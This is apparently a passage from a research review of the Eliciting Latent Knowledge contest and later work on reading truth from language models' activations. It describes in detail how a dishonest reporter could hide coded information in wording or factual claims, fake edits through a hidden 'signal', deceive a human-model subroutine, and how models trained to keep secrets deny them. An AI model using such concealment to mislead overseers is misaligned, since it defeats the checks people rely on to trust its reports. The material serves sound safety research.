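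The reader accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules, but still expected the detector to work in practice. The reader argued that a network's activations look meaningless to people but are shaped by how later parts of the same network use them, so another network should be able to learn to use them too. According to the reply, training could probably produce such a detector. For the proposals to work, however, the scrambled simulator must also be measurably closer to a model of people than the translator is. A detector powerful enough to undo the scrambling may also be powerful enough to build a model of people from scratch, and it would then succeed whatever reporter it was attached to. Interpretability researchers later met the same difficulty with translations so flexible that any network fits any algorithm.

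### Rewarding dependence on more than the footage

Other proposals reward a property that a translator has and a simulator lacks. Only a translator can give different answers about two scenes with identical footage, so these proposals favour reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's state changes. The Alignment Research Center gave the best of these entries honourable mentions but found that a reporter that guesses could defeat them. If a person watching the footage would think the diamond was 95 per cent likely to be there, this reporter answers "no" in 5 per cent of such scenes. It chooses which ones by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, so its answers vary regardless of whether the diamond is there.

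*ELK proposal make the reporter care about the predictor* describes an entry that tries to measure the right kind of variation. It takes two gradients with respect to the predictor's beliefs. One gives the changes in those beliefs that would most change the reporter's answer, and the other gives the changes that would most change the predicted footage. The method removes from the first whatever lies in the directions of the second, and sets

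penalty = length of the answer gradient / length of what remains

A pure simulator depends on the beliefs only through the footage, so its answer gradient has no component outside the footage directions and the penalty is very large. If an answer gradient has a component of 3 along the footage directions and 4 in other directions, its length is 5 and the penalty is 5/4 = 1.25.

The entrants believed ARC had grouped their proposal with those that the guessing reporter defeats, and they disagreed. They argued that their penalty depends on the predictor's whole distribution of beliefs, while the guessing reporter varies with individual samples from it. Someone could adapt the counterexample by making a simulator's answers depend on some irrelevant part of the distribution, but the answers would then match the human labels less accurately.

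That reply seems too hasty, because the penalty compares directions and ignores size. When a simulator is almost certain of its answer, a small change in the footage barely affects that answer. An equally slight dependence on something irrelevant would then lower the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The entrants had also found a counterexample themselves. A sophisticated predictor may contain a model of people, including what a person would think on seeing any given footage. A reporter could use that model and combine it with the actual footage. The penalty would pick up some dependence on the footage, but perhaps very little.

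### Answers that help a second model

If random variation is the problem, a developer could reward only variation that is useful to another model. In the most common version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, and more accurate guesses earn the reporter a higher reward. A translator should score higher than a simulator, whose answers reveal little beyond the footage. Other entries had the second model predict future observations, or carry out a task such as tampering with sensors or defending them. This family of proposals had more winners than any other.

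Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for an entry in which the predictor must predict the second half of the video by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language and using the answers. Some training scenes require a better understanding than any human has, and in those a reporter that simulates human answers would pass on too little information for a good prediction. Further training on questions that people have answered keeps the reporter's language close to normal.

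A reporter can defeat these proposals by encoding extra information in its answers. It might choose between "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "there is a diamond on the pedestal" depending on some unrelated activation, and the second model would learn to infer the activation from the wording. If each of twenty answers has eight equivalent wordings, the choice of wording can carry 60 bits. Where people don't know the truth, the reporter can also use the answers themselves as a code. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance that the true answer is "no". The true answers carry about 47 bits, while arbitrary answers can carry up to 100, so a reporter that ignores the truth can be more useful to the second model than an honest one. The Alignment Research Center thought such channels were essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions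 to entries defeated by them.

Better entries closed these channels by stripping answers of everything but their meaning or allowing only a few possible answers. Others required answers to be consistent with each other, so that a reporter could not make up each one separately. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing answers for length and unpredictability, and penalizing questions and answers that do not look human. They noted that keeping answers short might make the predictor worse.

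*ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* describes a contest entry in which an AI must periodically write down its internal state in words and continue from the note alone. Before the AI reads the note back, a "Synonymizer" rewrites it in a different form with the same meaning, which removes any code hidden in the wording.

These measures don't stop a reporter from encoding information in its factual claims. ARC's example is a reporter that makes claims about the dark side of the moon. No observation contradicts them and no other answer depends on them, so the reporter can use them to encode anything. A developer can avoid questions unrelated to the vault, but observations leave many relevant facts unsettled too. The owner built the reporter to find out whether anyone has tampered. If tampering is possible, the footage can't establish what really happened, and the reporter can use even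 its answer to that question as part of its code.

This attack needs an efficient way to hide information in a believable story and recover it, which may not always exist. ARC thought this family of proposals was most plausible when the second model has little computing power, since it might then be unable to decode the story. For its counterexample, ARC assumed that efficient codes are sometimes possible. It considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes to proposals in the family. In reply to a reader, Krakovna and colleagues conceded that a penalty on unpredictability would not handle the general case. The penalty works only if coded answers are less predictable than true ones. With the 100 questions above, it could rule out a code that uses all 100 bits but not one that uses only 47.

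The entrant with the note-taking AI also proposed training several AIs and swapping their notes. Each would probably settle on a different code, so an AI reading another's note would understand the ordinary meaning but not the coded part. However, continued swapping gives the AIs a reason to agree on a code, and the entrant acknowledged that their codes would eventually converge. The entrant also proposed giving the AI a few "free bits" in each note, with no assigned meaning, for important things that it cannot put into words. Interpretability researchers would then need to decode only those bits instead of a whole network. This would make their work much easier if a gap in human concepts fits into a few bits. But the hard case is a predictor whose concepts are foreign throughout, and the entrant worried that an AI restricted to its notes might perform much worse.

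### An entry without an agreed counterexample

In the comments on the results, one entrant held that no known counterexample applied to a proposal of theirs that had received an honourable mention. It trains a model in the opposite direction from a reporter. Given a question and its answer, the model gives a probability for every possible state z of the predictor's activations, including those for the footage, under a penalty for complexity. To answer a new question, the developer tries each possible answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

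P(answer | question) × P(z | question, answer)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the answer given the question and the predictor's state. The entrant expected the reporter to be honest because turning the word "diamond" into the predictor's representation of a diamond is simpler than working out every world in which a person would say "diamond".

ARC replied that it had grouped the entry with proposals to make the reporter useful to a second model, which hidden codes defeat. The entrant answered that a hidden code would not help here, because people supply the answers in the training data and the model only has to predict the activations that go with them. Any departure from the real distribution would therefore make its predictions worse. It turned out that ARC had been discussing a different submission by the same person. After looking at the right one, ARC agreed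 that it seemed more promising than the versions that hidden codes defeat.

ARC still suspected a counterexample. Suppose the model fills in the predictor's state roughly in the order of events, and at first treats the given answer as correct. If the answer being tested is "yes" in the scene with the perfect photograph, the model reaches the tampering before the theft. Hidden tampering hardly ever occurs in the training data, so the model infers that the person was probably fooled and stops relying on the answer. The theft is then no longer evidence against "yes", but the diamond in the footage is still evidence for it. ARC acknowledged that this was only a sketch, and that the proposal was harder to break than the penalty on late results. The entrant objected that behaving this way would not improve the model's performance in training, but later withdrew the comment.

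ARC also worried that training might produce a model that ignores the answers. A single yes-or-no answer can improve the prediction of the predictor's entire state by at most one bit on average, which may not be worth the added complexity.

Another reader raised a simpler problem. In the training data, "yes" goes with a diamond on the pedestal and also with a diamond in the footage, and the model may learn the two links separately. Suppose each link holds 99 per cent of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If the diamond is gone but a perfect photograph over the lens still shows it, the footage link favours "yes" and the pedestal link favours "no", so the two answers remain equally likely. If the footage link instead holds 99.9 per cent of the time, the method gives "yes" a probability of 91 per cent. Swapping the figures for the two links gives "no" a probability of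 91 per cent.

The entrant's remedy was to use scenes that other people would find hard to judge, labelled by an operator who knows what happened. This strengthens the link to the pedestal, at least for tampering that an operator can stage. The entrant also thought a tie would be tolerable, because an AI that planned by this method would try to keep both the real diamond and its picture in place.

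## Contest proposals that compare, alter or retrain the predictor

Most of the entries discussed so far leave the predictor alone and look for signs of a bad reporter in the reporter's answers or workings. Other entrants compared the predictor's states in similar scenes, edited those states to see how the reporter responded, or trained the predictor differently.

### Small changes in the world

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber hides a theft behind a screen that shows the camera a film of the vault with the diamond in place. Raising the screen takes 1 second on the first attempt, 0.5 seconds on the second, 0.25 on the third, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up too fast to be visible in the footage, as could happen with a camera that takes a frame every 3 milliseconds.

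| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | A screen going up | Gone | Gone |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | A screen going up | Gone | Gone |
| 9 | 3.9 milliseconds | A half-raised screen in one or two frames | Gone | Gone |
| 10 | 2.0 milliseconds | Nothing unusual | Gone | Still there |

The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, but the simulator gives opposite answers. It infers the scene from the footage, and that inference can jump even when the footage changes smoothly with the scene. Similarly, a clock's hour hand turns smoothly, but the time someone reads from it jumps from almost twelve to zero as the hand passes the top.

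The only prize-winner ARC lists for this idea is Sam Marks. To exploit the jump, a developer finds pairs of scenes in which the predictor's states z and z′ are close together, and sets

penalty = average difference between the reporter's two answers, over pairs with |z − z′| < ε

where ε is the largest distance that counts as close. Even a truthful "yes" turns into "no" at the point where a theft only just succeeds, so ARC suggested asking about things that should change gradually, such as the positions of objects.

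This only works if similar states of the predictor represent similar worlds. Suppose the predictor instead represents the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is on the pedestal" adds one word to a description of perhaps 10,000, but the new description is of a theft. If a perfect photograph covers the lens in both cases, the footage is the same, and the simulator outputs "yes" for both descriptions. The translator's answer changes from "yes" to "no", so the penalty applies to the translator.

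A developer could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example one in which small changes to the state cause only small changes a moment later. ARC was unsure that such a representation exists in general, and the world can change abruptly. Suppose two balls slide without friction towards a ridge one metre high, one at 4.4 metres per second and the other at 4.5. The first slides back and the second goes over, so a few seconds later they are on opposite sides. A reporter that gives their positions correctly must also give sharply different answers for the two balls. ARC had not found a definition of continuity under which the translator reliably does better than the simulator. The penalty might still be useful with a network that represents positions as quantities, since the counterexample relies on a predictor that does not.

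### How much of the predictor a reporter needs

ARC's own proposal for comparing predictors was to penalize reporters that work with many of them. It failed when the real predictor was simple to describe. After the contest, other researchers reworked the proposal. They asked how small a predictor could be while the reporter attached to it still answered every training question correctly, and they measured size in logic gates, the elementary operations of a circuit, instead of length of description. A model of atoms is large by that measure, even though its laws are few, because the circuit must apply them to every atom.

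The translator does almost none of the inference itself, so it needs nearly the whole predictor. The simulator needs at most the part of the predictor that models people, which it can borrow for its own use. Each reporter then gets the score

size of the reporter − size of the smallest predictor that keeps its answers correct

and the lower score wins. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 million gates, of which 100 million model people, while the translator has 1,500 million and the simulator 800 million. The translator scores 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 and the simulator 800 − 100 = 700, so the translator wins despite being almost twice as large. It would win at any size below 1,700 million gates, which is the size of the simulator plus the part of the predictor that does not model people.

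The checking simulator that defeated ARC's version gains nothing here, because each gate it checks adds at least one gate to its own size and only one to the smallest predictor that passes. The researchers could not rule out a cleverer check that identifies the predictor without examining every gate, though they thought one would be hard to construct. Their penalty always gives the translator some advantage, but a large enough translator still loses.

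The simulator could also carry its own model of people, but that would only worsen its score. Christiano and colleagues had considered borrowing in general and did not expect it to matter much, because a reporter prevented from using the predictor's model of people could still learn its own, and that might still be simpler than translating.

### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski won a prize for a test based on the idea of intervening on a Bayes net. An intervention sets one variable by hand, leaves everything before it unchanged, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Setting the diamond to be gone therefore changes only what happens afterwards, whereas learning that it is gone would lead someone to infer that a robber probably came in.

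The test begins with a person questioning the reporter about an ordinary scene. The person picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's, such as "no" to "Is the diamond on the pedestal at twenty seconds?", though these could also be chosen at random. The developer then searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, and reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation with that change. The person asks the reporter more questions and judges whether its answers are consistent with each other.

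With a translator, the search should change the variables that record where the diamond is at twenty seconds. When the predictor continues from there, the diamond is still missing at thirty seconds. A simple simulator depends only on the footage, so the search has to alter enough of the frames around twenty seconds to convince a person. Nothing else depends on those frames, so at thirty seconds the footage shows the diamond again, and the reporter's answer is that it is back on the pedestal.

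The person can also ask for a theft that leaves the footage unchanged. They know the diamond is gone from the edited scene because they specified the theft, but a reporter that works from the footage can't detect it. Edits therefore let people label thefts that no human operator could have staged.

The search is easiest when each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. ARC did not think this was possible in general, for the same reason that it rejected fixed limits on what a reporter may read. A reporter whose answers don't depend on a fixed set is "non-local", and the right edit is then unclear. If a predictor stores a list of claims and fifty of them depend on the diamond being present, changing only one makes the list inconsistent.

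A non-local reporter can also fake the intervention. It monitors one part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond was stolen at twenty seconds". It then simulates a person who sees the same footage but answers questions on that assumption.

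Suppose an honest edit has to change 500 values in the predictor and the signal consists of 20 yes-or-no values. The signal can carry 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages, and each takes at most 20 changes. The search for the smallest edit will therefore choose a message over the honest edit, and the reporter's answers will all be consistent with that message. In normal use nobody alters the signal, so the reporter repeats what people would believe.

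Demski suggested penalizing reporters that always look for messages in the same place, but a message doesn't need a fixed place. Adding random noise to the state might scramble the message, though repeating it protects against this. If noise flips each copy of a value 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five copies is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In this example, five copies still take at most 100 changes, while the honest edit takes 500. The noise may also do more damage to a translator than to a reporter that reads messages, because a translator's answers depend on the details of the state.

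Having one reporter make the edit and another answer the questions might work better, because the second could read the message only if it had learned the first one's code. Another option is to compress the edited state before showing it to the reporter, which might discard the message as irrelevant detail. However, the reporters might learn the same code, and a message might survive the compression. These measures make cheating harder, which could be enough in practice, but they don't rule it out.

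### The same operation in language models

Interpretability researchers often edit a network's state too, using activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

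Patching is harder to fake because the replacement comes from a real run of the model, whereas the search in Demski's test can produce any change, including a message. But combining parts of two real states can produce a state that the network would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common methods of intervention moved real networks' activations away from their natural range.

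Edited states that differ from natural ones often do no harm, because later layers ignore the difference. But in small artificial examples, Grant and colleagues showed that an unnatural state can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that this pathway may produce exactly the output the researcher expected. This is a fake intervention that nobody trained the network to perform. As a partial remedy, they added a training penalty that kept edited states closer to natural ones. The penalty did not reduce accuracy in a language model with seven billion parameters. A similar restriction in Demski's test would rule out signals that never occur naturally, but a rare natural pattern could still serve as a signal.

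Patching also has a version of the non-local problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proved that the measured effect of a component also includes its interactions with other components. For example, if an alarm sounds when either of two sensors detects a robber, switching off one sensor seems to have no effect, and someone who tests the sensors one at a time may conclude that neither matters. The paper found such errors in a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, where some components looked more important than they were and others did not show up at all.

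An edit can also succeed because the method of reading the network is too flexible. *Causal Abstraction* tests explanations with interventions much like these, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports near-perfect results on such tests even for networks with random, untrained weights. The learned translations also worked on new test data, so testing on scenes held back from training would not expose the problem. The problem may be smaller in practice, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. If that holds up, developers could restrict themselves to simple translations and small, well-defined edits. But researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which would tend to miss a counterexample.

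### Updating the reporter as the predictor grows

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals that avoid starting with an alien predictor. The developer trains a series of gradually stronger predictors M₁, M₂, …, each with its own reporter R₁, R₂, …, and minimizes

error of Rₖ₊₁ on the questions + λ × complexity of the change from Rₖ to Rₖ₊₁

The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about it. The developer hopes that, for each later predictor, adjusting the translator will be easier than replacing it with a simulator.

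This can work even when the final translator is far more complex than a simulator. Suppose a simulator takes 11,000 bits to describe, and each new predictor adds 500 bits to the translator. After a hundred steps the translator has grown by 50,000 bits, so an ordinary complexity penalty would favor the simulator. But at each step in the series, updating the translator takes only 500 bits, while switching to a simulator takes 11,000. The Alignment Research Center connected this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small changes.

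ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track whole objects, such as the diagonally moving patterns called gliders, and another might track single cells. There may be no natural halfway point between them. The predictor can still change gradually, by running both methods and averaging their predictions:

prediction = 0.99 × prediction from objects + 0.01 × prediction from cells

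The weight on cells can then rise from 1 per cent to 100. But the translator needs a complete dictionary for cells before it can translate anything from the new method, however small that method's weight. If the dictionary takes 50,000 bits, a simulator for the new part is much shorter, at 11,000 bits. The result would be a mixed reporter, which translates what the predictor represents as objects and simulates a person for whatever it represents only as cells.

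A predictor might learn to translate between its two methods to make its own predictions, for example by simulating one important region cell by cell and the rest as objects. The reporter could then reuse the translation. ARC replied that in the hard case translation is more complex than either method, so the predictor may gain more from using the same bits to improve the new method until it replaces the old one.

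A reader of the results suggested training the chain in the other direction. Each predictor's activations would become questions for the next stronger predictor to answer, so only the weakest predictor would need a reporter to answer people's questions. If a link failed by imitating the weaker predictor, it would lose only the small difference in knowledge between the two. The reader noted that this also depends on steady progress, because a sudden jump in ability could make imitation the simpler option for that link.

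### Making the predictor use human concepts

Karnofsky suggested preventing the mismatch by adding a training term that rewards the predictor when people doing "digital neuroscience" on it find it easy to study and full of interesting things. A network with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons nobody could interpret.

ARC's main objection was that the predictor would be weaker. A commenter asked why ARC did not also object to the other penalties, since they all push a reporter away from the solution that needs the least compute. The answer was that the other penalties do not change the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10 per cent as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120 per cent of the predictor's. Extra effort on the reporter would not make up for a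 weaker predictor.

The reward is also hard to define. A network rewarded for containing interesting things may develop neurons that look interesting but do nothing. The developer would need to require that those neurons take part in the real computation, and ARC had no definition that ensured this. The idea might work if digital neuroscience became good enough, but then most of the solution would come from progress in interpretability.

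*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a less ambitious version of this trade. Its language models are trained with almost all their weights set to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. A sparse model performs the same tasks with much smaller circuits than an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Sparsity reduces what a model of a given size can do, though making the model larger eases the trade-off. ARC's worry about lost capability was therefore justified, but researchers can measure the loss and perhaps reduce it. A small circuit may still compute an unfamiliar concept, such as "diamond, or perfect photograph of one", so sparsity helps people find mismatches more than it prevents them.

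### Using a human model as a subroutine

Another way to encourage translation is to make it useful to the predictor. The predictor runs until it reaches a state S, and the reporter translates S into a state S′ of the human model. A separate AI then does inference from S′ in the human model, possibly much better than a person could, and the reporter translates the result back for the predictor to use. A translator may save the predictor some work this way, but a human simulator doesn't, because it has to do the human inference itself to produce S′. The question-and-answer entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar relies on a similar incentive.

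The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might make even more use of the human model by deceiving it. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe a vault containing a computer that is running the calculation and will open a trapdoor if the result is even. To predict whether the trapdoor opens, the human model has to do the calculation itself. A human model that spent nearly all its time this way would be about as useful to the predictor as it could be, even though S′ would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

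A variation makes this kind of deception harder by handing the computation over to the human model at a random moment and for a random length of time. Sometimes the predictor continues from the result, and sometimes people ask the human model what is happening. Since the translating component has no information about which will come next, it has to produce a state that works for both. After training, the developer can run the predictor without these handovers and use the human model only to answer questions, so the method need not slow the finished system much.

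A dishonest translating component can still serve both purposes. It can use the predictor's knowledge to work out what several extra, imaginary cameras would show, and give the human model those views as well. The views are accurate, help with prediction, and lead to correct answers in every training scene. But some plans would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the human model would then report that the diamond was safe even though the predictor had inferred that it was gone.

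## What has been read out of language models since

Everyone in the contest argued about hypothetical predictors. By the end of 2022, researchers had begun to check how real language models store facts. They wanted to find out whether a fact can be read from a simple combination of activations or only from a complicated function of the whole state. Most experiments since then have looked for a "direction", which is slightly more general than a neuron. A direction is a list of weights, one per activation, that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones.

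### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find such a direction without giving the probe any right answers. A probe that never sees human answers can't learn to copy human mistakes from them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

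The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model processes both versions and the researcher records the activations. Subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No", removes most of the trace of the word itself. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average over all questions of

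[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalizes hedging. A probe that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across ten sets of two-choice questions and five models, CCS was right an average of 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that neither option came up too often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent.

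A second test bears more directly on ELK. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, to induce the models to continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected, so the evidence comes from only one, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads the model's activations, went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

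The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which requires knowing the correct answers, though they described a way that could, in principle, work without them.

### A character's opinion fits just as well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no special connection with knowledge. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum could express it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

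They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, for CCS and two other methods that use no labels. Many of the CCS probes detected the random word perfectly. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in both experiments.

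A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to sort texts by topic, and in the worked examples Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other two unlabelled methods mostly classified the texts about companies correctly.

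Alice's opinion corresponds to the human simulator. A person's beliefs are usually consistent, so they satisfy the same logical conditions as the truth. If the diamond is gone and a perfect photograph of it covers the lens, a direct translator gives "the diamond is there" a probability of 0 and its negation 1, while a human simulator gives 1 and 0. Both have zero loss. ARC had hoped that richer consistency checks across many scenes might distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues expect a simulated believer to pass richer checks too, because a model that predicts human text well will need features for what various people believe.

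They add a caveat in a footnote. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe that only checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the earlier one would give the same results, so it is unclear whether the probe tracked a belief. The company experiment rules out that shortcut, but the probe could have used another, such as reversing the answer for companies.

Newer methods have the same problem. Canavan and colleagues gave models a right and a wrong solution to each of several maths problems, and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and changing the tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods pick up whatever is most prominent in the model. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with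 political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give the opinions middling scores, so nearly all the spread in scores would come from the maths. For every method that lacked labels for the task itself, the maths accounted for less than 60 per cent of the spread.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests the opposite situation, in which the wanted concept does not stand out at all. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. When the researchers used it to pick the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant "mentions the sun", it did no better than guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, but the owner of a predictor with no natural concept of a diamond would be in much the same position.

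### The models that err for Bob

Results are better when labels are allowed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a particular mistake when it names Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" is true for Bob and false for Alice.

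The researchers trained probes only on prompts that named Alice, then tested them on prompts that named Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either, just as two different reporters can fit the same training data. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly still matched the correct answer. Some probes in later layers matched the model's output instead, so the researchers proposed a rule for choosing an early enough layer.

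The paper's headline figure is that the best probe "recovers 89 per cent", which is easy to misread as accuracy. It comes from a measure called AUROC: pick one true and one false statement at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the probe scores the true one higher. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then computed

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer in Bob's prompts, which roughly measures how well the untruthful output tracks the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

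A harder test came closer to ELK, where people can label only the easy cases. For each set of questions, the researchers chose a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between them. It still scored a false statement above a true one in about a fifth of pairs.

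CCS recovered 54 per cent on this test, but only 15 per cent when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones. This is a problem because the main reason to want such a method was that it could use questions nobody can label.

The labelled probes are the best evidence that real networks resemble the easy case. But the experiment started with models that had already learned many of the facts, then trained them to answer differently when the name was Bob, mostly through restricted changes to the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the best probe's share on the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent, averaged over all but one of the base models. A model trained from the start to satisfy Bob might store information differently. Bob's mistakes also follow explicit rules, about subjects such as capital cities and sums. The hard questions are harder than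 the training ones, but the researchers had the answers to all of them.

### Finding a hidden word

Researchers have to choose what a probe should detect before they train it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, set a more open task based on the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, to give hints about the word without ever using it or confirming a correct guess. The word was absent from the training data, so each copy had to infer it from example hints.

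They tried to extract the secret word from these models using text alone, and also using two interpretability tools that examine a model's internals. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this step to the activations of a middle layer, to list the words the model seems closest to producing at that point. In the copy whose secret was "smile", that word became highly probable around layers 30 to 37, often at common words such as "a" or "the", but disappeared before the output.

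A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 16,000. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers looked for the features most active while the model gave its hints and matched them to words.

Each method had ten tries per model. The table gives the percentage of models for which at least one try produced the secret word.

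| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Cleverly worded prompts | 17.5% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is…", before any hints | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| A second language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per try | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per try | 55% |

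Both tools found traces of a word that the models never wrote, but a second model that played the game by guessing from hints did better. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably point out that guessing from hints would not work on a model that was hiding an objective. The tools' scores somewhat overstate how well they work, though. Each tool had five guesses in each of ten tries, which makes up to fifty candidates, and the researchers read layer 32 because they had seen secret words appear there. Someone who didn't know any of the secrets would have had to find the right layer first.

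The tools looked less useful in the follow-up. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of model with a secret: one that follows coded instructions, and one that assumes the user is a woman (or a man) while denying that it has any such information. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders again helped a small language model guess the secrets, but writing the first words of the model's reply for it worked better, with success rates above 90 per cent for both new kinds. One reason the tools did worse is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little to find in the activations.

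They also corrected an earlier draft, in which they had trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides their secrets. This left such strong traces that the tools were "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo model. For the new versions, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The models in the first Taboo study were also trained without this mixture, so that study's figures for the tools may be too high for the same reason.

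Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the way a habit is planted in a model affects how easily it can be detected. They gave models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the military was mentioned. They planted each habit in seven ways and tuned the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Even so, four interpretability methods varied widely in how easily they could detect the habit across versions. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it at the end, and usually much harder to find in a fresh model that had acquired it by training on another model's replies. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, but the result makes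 any single score on a planted secret hard to interpret.

### Secrets that nobody planted

The obvious remedy is to study something a model hides for other reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese open models, whose developers train them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these topics but occasionally gave correct ones, so the models contained the knowledge. The researchers collected 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers.

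The best methods for eliciting the truth included letting the model continue plain text instead of a chat, showing it examples of honest answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. Asking the model whether its own answer was true caught falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less computation. No method removed every falsehood. The test is more realistic than Taboo, and the probes did well in it, but the answer key came from another language model that had no trouble giving the facts. The knowledge was also easy to elicit, since a change of format was often enough.

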